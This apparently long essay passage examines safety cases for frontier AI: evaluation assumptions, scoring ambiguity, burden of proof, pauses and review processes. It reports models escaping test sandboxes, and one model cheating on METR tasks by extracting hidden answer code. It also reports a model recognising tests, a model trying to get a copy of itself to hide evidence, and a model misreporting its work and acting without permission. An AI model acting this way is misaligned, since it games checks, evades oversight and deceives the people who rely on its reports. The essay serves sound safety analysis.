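Safety cases for AI models rely heavily on tests, which rest on their own assumptions. For example, developers testing a model's hacking skills often assume it can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests where this assumption was false. Anthropic ran them with an outside company, Irregular, and told its models they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April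 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. The first two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing.

This was the second such disclosure by a major AI developer that month, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software weakness. A safety case with the leaf "the test environment has no internet access" would have been wrong in both incidents. A routine check of the connections before testing could have caught only Anthropic's mistake, because Anthropic's barrier had a gap from the start, while OpenAI's was in place until the models got past it.

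Such a leaf can easily go unexamined because it looks like a plain fact about the equipment. When two companies share the work, each may also assume that the other has checked it.

The false assumption also makes the test results weaker evidence. Anthropic says its models might have behaved differently if they had been told they had internet access. The tests therefore show how the models behaved when misinformed about their surroundings, and the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

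### One model, three measurements

A test can also run as planned and still fail to settle the value it was meant to measure. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

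| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A safety case could still quote the first row with its interval and appear to have dealt with the uncertainty. But the interval covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule, not the doubt about which rule is right, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. If the case needed the time horizon to be below 40 hours, whether the leaf passed would depend on the choice of rule.

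Running the same tests again would not resolve the doubt. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR would need more long tasks, and tasks that a model can't pass by cheating.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If a safety case used this conclusion, those scores would need their own leaves, because an error in them could now change the result.

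### When a model recognises a test

A language model, unlike the hospital's film-reading software, may behave differently when somebody is testing it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in ten, except when it recognises that a task is a test, in which case it always behaves well. If it never recognised a test, it would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tests without misbehaving, so a clean run would be strong evidence against this kind of misbehaviour. If it recognised nine tests in ten, it would misbehave in only one test in 100 on average and have about a 60% chance of a clean run. Even 100 tests would miss the problem 37% of the time. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

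METR's observation shows that this doubt is reasonable but doesn't establish how large it is. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated quite openly despite its awareness. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. The inference is weaker for behaviour a model hides well, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

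A model can also make the opposite mistake. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model considered whether it was on the real internet and decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for frontier AI usually start too late. An aircraft engine is approved on the basis of design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many. Safety cases for AI models tend to start from a finished model and conclude that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. If the tests rest on a false assumption, or the model detects that it is being tested, little other evidence supports the case.

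Feakins and colleagues also question which hazards get onto the list. One influential framework deals only with catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. In another framework, they found a claim about cyberattacks that rested on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument makes doubts harder to find, because a reviewer can't question reasoning that nobody has written down.

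They recommend that developers identify hazards from the start and track them in a log throughout the system's life. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept each remaining risk. As an example of what a developer might accept, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. But those rates come from tests, so a risk owner who accepted the remaining risk would also be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

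One reply to part of this criticism is that nobody can yet say in detail which training decisions produce which behaviour, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many numerical methods from older industries to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. They also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss safety throughout a system's life, though only briefly.

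The Nimrod is a harder example for Feakins and colleagues because its safety case came from the tradition they want AI developers to learn from, with numbered hazards, formal grades and an independent adviser. They use "paper safety" to describe what results when people do safety cases badly and merely confirm what they already believe. The term fits the Nimrod case, so adopting the older methods doesn't guarantee that developers will find the important doubts. The sample argument Feakins and colleagues give covers only two dangers: a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, and one that helps somebody build weapons of mass destruction. They offer it as an illustration, but it doesn't show how a developer would know that such a list was complete.

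Others doubt that AI developers should write safety cases at all. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They also reject Bowen and colleagues' claim that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case, because safety engineers keep evaluating a system after its release.

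### Ways to find the missing doubts

Bringing in outsiders helps only if they read the reports, and QinetiQ, though independent, did not. Haddon-Cave recalls similar evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that people with the skill to challenge a safety case are too often missing. For the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to play a major part, because they knew most about it and their own lives depended on it.

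Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

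Reviewers can also check a case against a list of common mistakes, which takes less work. A British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that draws on the Nimrod case. In one of Kelly's "traps", as Haddon-Cave describes them, a diagram shows that the developers have dealt with every hazard, but the hazard log it refers to is much less clear. A reviewer who knew of that trap would have opened the Nimrod's log. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

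Anthropic's review is some evidence that a specific warning helps. Anthropic began it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 random records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Knowing what to look for made the search practical. But nobody knows how many incidents the review missed. At the time, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. A list of doubts also can't include a mistake nobody has discovered, and OpenAI's warning came too late to prevent the incidents in April.

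Assessors could instead make a general allowance for missing doubts, for example by adding five percentage points to the total. Any particular figure is hard to justify, and a team that had searched for a day could claim the same allowance as one that had searched for a year. Assessors could base the allowance on evidence by having two reviewers search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 doubts and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's doubts. If the second was equally good at finding the rest, those 15 are half of all the doubts, so there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five were missed by both. The true number will be higher if some doubts are hard for everybody to see, and the students who separately wrote versions of the same program show that people often make related mistakes.

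Developers can also design safeguards against causes they haven't identified. Fire suppression in the Nimrod's bay might have helped whether the fuel came from a loose coupling or from refuelling, even if nobody had thought of either. Physically separating a test network from the internet protects against many configuration mistakes that nobody has listed. These safeguards work only against the kind of harm they were built for, so developers still have to anticipate that harm, such as a fire, even if they miss some of its causes.

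Monitoring can reveal a missing doubt after operation begins, but this helps only if somebody then reopens the case. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call". The entry for H73 could have listed such a rupture in advance as a reason to re-examine the hazard. By contrast, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of internet access, though the harm had already happened. AI developers also face the problem that training can teach a model to hide what monitoring is meant to detect. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents and on whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour.

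### Comparing the list with later incidents

Investigators could measure how well lists of doubts work by checking them against later incidents. For each incident, they would check whether the safety case, as it stood beforehand, listed the cause. If it did, they would also check whether the doubt was graded correctly, since even a well-judged risk sometimes leads to harm. If the cause was listed for only ten of 50 incidents, better grading could have helped with at most those ten, and developers should put more effort into finding missing doubts.

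The comparison would need strict rules, because a vague entry such as "the software may fail" matches almost any incident. An entry should count only if it was specific enough for somebody to have acted on it. People who don't know about the incident could make that judgement, to limit hindsight bias. The study should also include near misses such as the rupture on XV227, because serious accidents are rare and waiting for them would take decades.

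Planting faults would give a quicker answer. An organiser could add 20 realistic errors, such as an open network connection or a scoring rule that rewards cheating, to copies of a safety case and its test setup, then count how many the reviewers find. If they found 12, the success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The organiser could then compare how well outsiders, checklists and ordinary review catch the same errors. The results would apply only to faults like those the organiser thought of, so the comparison with real incidents would still be necessary.

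## When should doubt stop, limit or delay operation?

Even after a thorough review, somebody has to decide what to do about the doubts that nobody can resolve yet. People who disagree about this often agree on the evidence but differ on who has the burden of proof. An unresolved doubt is a reason not to operate a system if the developer has to show that it is safe, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

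Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, and arithmetic gives part of the reason for that burden to grow with the possible harm. The most doubt a decision-maker can tolerate is B / (A + B), where A is the harm from using an unsafe system and B is the harm from refusing a safe one. If A is 99 times B, the limit is 1%, and if A is 9,999 times B, it is 0.01%. The developer therefore has to prove more as the stakes rise, but there is no point at which the burden suddenly shifts from one party to another.

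When the required confidence is very high, the developer can't meet it by argument alone, because few people would believe an expert who claimed 99.99% confidence in a complicated new system. The only way left to justify operation is to reduce A by limiting who uses the system or what it can do.

A decision-maker can therefore do more than approve or refuse. Refusal makes sense when the system has a known flaw, because more evidence won't remove it. Waiting makes sense if new evidence will arrive soon and could change the decision. Narrowing the system's use protects the people left out from its mistakes, but also denies them its benefits. A safeguard can limit the harm even if nobody learns anything new about the system. The decision-maker can also accept the doubt on stated conditions, with a date for review and a specified result that would stop operation sooner.

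### The hospital's decision

The software missed no collapsed lungs on the 40 portable films, but the upper bound on its miss rate is still 7.2%. Testing it on 300 such films could lower the bound to about 1%. Five portable films a month show a collapsed lung, so collecting the remaining 260 would take 52 months. During that time, another 260 patients would have a collapsed lung on a portable film.

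Suppose a radiologist reads a flagged film within 15 minutes. Without the software, a film waits two hours. With it, an unflagged film waits six minutes longer. The 260 patients would then wait this long in total:

| Choice | Films flagged | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the software off until the tests are complete | 0 | 520 hours |
| Use it on fixed-scanner films and run it unseen on portable ones | 0 | Up to 546 hours |
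| Use it on all films, if it misses 7.2% | 241 | About 100 hours |
| Use it on all films, if it misses 1% | 257 | About 70 hours |

When the software runs unseen, it examines portable films without changing the queue, and staff compare its answers with the radiologists' readings. This produces evidence as fast as waiting does, and patients with films from fixed scanners benefit in the meantime. It is better than waiting unless the extra six minutes matter to the portable patients, and the hospital could prevent that delay by reading their films first.

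Using the software despite the doubt is far better for the portable patients than either alternative. On these figures, it would have to miss about 95% of their collapsed lungs before their average wait became longer than it is now. Learning whether the miss rate is 1% or 7% would not change the decision, so withholding the software for four more years of testing would be hard to justify.

A much larger error could change the decision, for example if the software recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. But large errors can be found quickly. If the software misses half of the collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, five films from such patients have a 97% chance of including at least one miss. The hospital could probably collect those films in a month or two by running the software without showing clinicians its results, so a short delay is worth much more than a long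 one.

### If radiologists come to rely on the flag

These figures depend on radiologists reading an unflagged film as carefully as before. After months of accurate flags, they might start to treat a missing flag as a sign that the lung is fine.

Suppose radiologists now overlook 2% of collapsed lungs at the first reading, or about five of the 260, and would notice every one that the software flagged. With a miss rate of 7.2%, the software would leave 19 unflagged. If radiologists overlooked 2% of those, they would diagnose nearly every patient at the first reading. If they overlooked 28%, they would miss five patients, as many as without the software. At 50%, they would miss nine, and a patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed may wait far longer than two hours. Radiologists could realistically overlook a larger share of the unflagged cases, because the software tends to miss small collapses,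 which are probably harder for people to see as well.

The doubt about the miss rate would matter if radiologists overlooked every unflagged collapse, because the software would then help only if it missed fewer than 2% of collapses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 149 films without a miss, which means another 22 months of testing.

The hospital can get an answer sooner by testing the radiologists. It could take 20 old films that show small collapses, leave them unflagged and mix them into a practice session that looks like ordinary work. If the radiologists overlook none, the upper bound on the share they overlook is about 14%. Multiplying this by the software's upper bound of 7.2% gives about 1%, which is below the present 2%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The hospital would have to repeat the test, since reliance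 on the software can grow slowly.

On these figures, the hospital can reasonably run the software for two months with its flags hidden, then use it on portable films for a year. It would show the flags only to radiologists, test their reading every six months, and switch the software off on nights when one radiologist covers two hospitals and has time only for flagged films. It should also decide in advance what would end the trial. For example, nine or more misses among the year's 60 collapsed lungs would be a good reason to stop, because there is only about a 3% chance of that many if the true miss rate is 7.2%.

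### When a developer can't rule out a danger

Developers of frontier AI choose among the same options, and some have published their reasons. Anthropic's alignment researchers noted in 2024 that the cleanest argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Once testers can't rule out that ability, the developer needs a different argument.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a case. Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons well enough to need stronger protections. Its policy at the time required those protections if a model had reached the danger threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The policy therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wanted lighter protections.

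Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with the stronger protections. These protections included more than 100 controls against theft of the model, and classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic expected the protections to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate questions, but it could remove them later if the model turned out not to need them. Because the drawbacks were fairly small and the decision was reversible, Anthropic didn't need to settle the doubt before the release.

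OpenAI faced a more expensive version of the problem in August 2026. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, Critical includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

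OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slower pace to both the break-in and the uncertainty about Astra.

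Further tests confirmed the danger. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because OpenAI had treated the doubt as a danger, it had several weeks to strengthen its safeguards before it knew it needed them.

OpenAI then decided that the safeguards were good enough and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation helps explain why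 OpenAI uses classifiers and monitoring as well as refusals.

In both cases, the company that built the model also decided whether its protections were sufficient.

### A cancelled release and a restarted run

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the planned model GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two respects, in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

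OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026. It hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. More testing would not have removed the flaw, so cancelling was the right choice. But the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if safety and profit conflicted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model.

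It is harder to say when a developer may resume work that it has stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company restored limited access after new tests, more training and closer monitoring, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A critic on the Alignment Forum objects in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* that nobody had set a formal standard for restoring access. The critic cites a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for two thresholds, with stricter conditions for resuming than for stopping.

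It makes sense to set a lower threshold of doubt for resuming work than for pausing it. If a developer pauses when its doubt exceeds 5% and resumes as soon as it falls to 4.9%, a small, chance improvement in one test could restart the work, although the developer has hardly learned anything. Requiring the doubt to fall to 2% would prevent this. A failure that the tests missed is also evidence against the tests, so good results from repeating them shouldn't be enough to restart the work.

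On 18 August, OpenAI was holding back its largest training run to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In September, it paused training of its most capable models again because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Stricter monitoring may have helped OpenAI notice the agent, so the second pause doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake. A standard written in advance would have let others judge whether the evidence in August was sufficient.

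### A veto for each reviewer

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are hard to predict.

Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's decision process for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, somebody else looks for gaps in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that may undermine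 the case, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every run that depends on that case.

A veto puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, because they have to convince every reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of recognising an unsafe run and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and they judge independently. If any one of them could veto a run, they would stop 94% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. If a majority had to object, they would stop 65% of unsafe runs and only 3% of safe ones. The veto is therefore better when an unsafe run could do much more harm than an unnecessary delay.

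Real reviewers would be less independent, since they read the same documents and work for the same company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management. Commercial pressure can also affect the people who prepare the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports a reorganisation, which OpenAI called streamlining, before the company's expected stock market listing.

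The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

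### Irreversible harm, delay and rivals

The case for precaution is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Anything learned after an irreversible step comes too late to change the decision, so being able to decide later has a value of its own.

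The form of release matters because an AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall a copy that somebody has downloaded or stolen. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this difference, since one of its criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Another is that the risk must be measurable. The 2025 version put deliberate underperformance in tests in a research category because it did not meet all the criteria. A strict precautionary rule might instead require more protection where measurement is poor.

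Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a patient dies because the hospital left its software switched off, switching it on later won't undo the death. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. OpenAI makes a similar case for Astra, claiming that such models can help defenders repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Giving trusted defenders access first is a sensible compromise if the developer can tell them from attackers.

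The size of the possible harm also affects who should be allowed to accept it. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must happen and tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks unlimited damage is a very different matter. This distinction is useful because a developer can pay for a broken server, but no company can compensate for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards.

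Developers also argue that a pause by one company may give the lead to a less careful rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

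A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% if it continues, 2% if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 10% if it pauses and a less careful rival overtakes it. Pausing is then safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below 37.5%. Any developer can see itself as the careful one, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate the chance of being overtaken. The calculation also assumes that the rival's risk replaces the developer's own. If both would otherwise continue and each adds to the danger, a pause removes one of the two risks even if the rival takes the lead.

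Common standards would reduce the conflict, since a company that paused would have less to fear from rivals. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared rules.

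This places the burden on developers but leaves open who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle what role governments would have. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI, in a separate proposal for international standards, wrote that the standards would not automatically lead to licensing or compulsory review before release. Without enforcement, a company that kept to the limits could fall behind one that ignored them.

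### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Developers could publish whether further testing confirmed each danger they had been unable to rule out. Within a month, OpenAI confirmed the danger it had suspected in Astra. If testing confirmed nine such suspicions out of ten, there would be a strong case for acting on them early, even if that meant a long pause. If it confirmed only one in ten, safeguards that cause little disruption, such as Anthropic's classifiers, might still be worthwhile, but long pauses would be harder to defend unless the possible harm was extreme.

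Outside assessors could check whether the evidence justifies continuing. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

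Shared thresholds also need a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. Developers could at least compare their figures if they ran their models on the same secret set of texts, held by an independent body.

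The claim about rivals can also be tested. Researchers could record whether other companies sped up their releases, slowed down or carried on as planned during each pause. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it describes as independent of any safety incidents. If competitors gain little during delays of that length, the fear of being overtaken is a poor reason to reject a short pause, though it might still be a good reason to reject one lasting a year.
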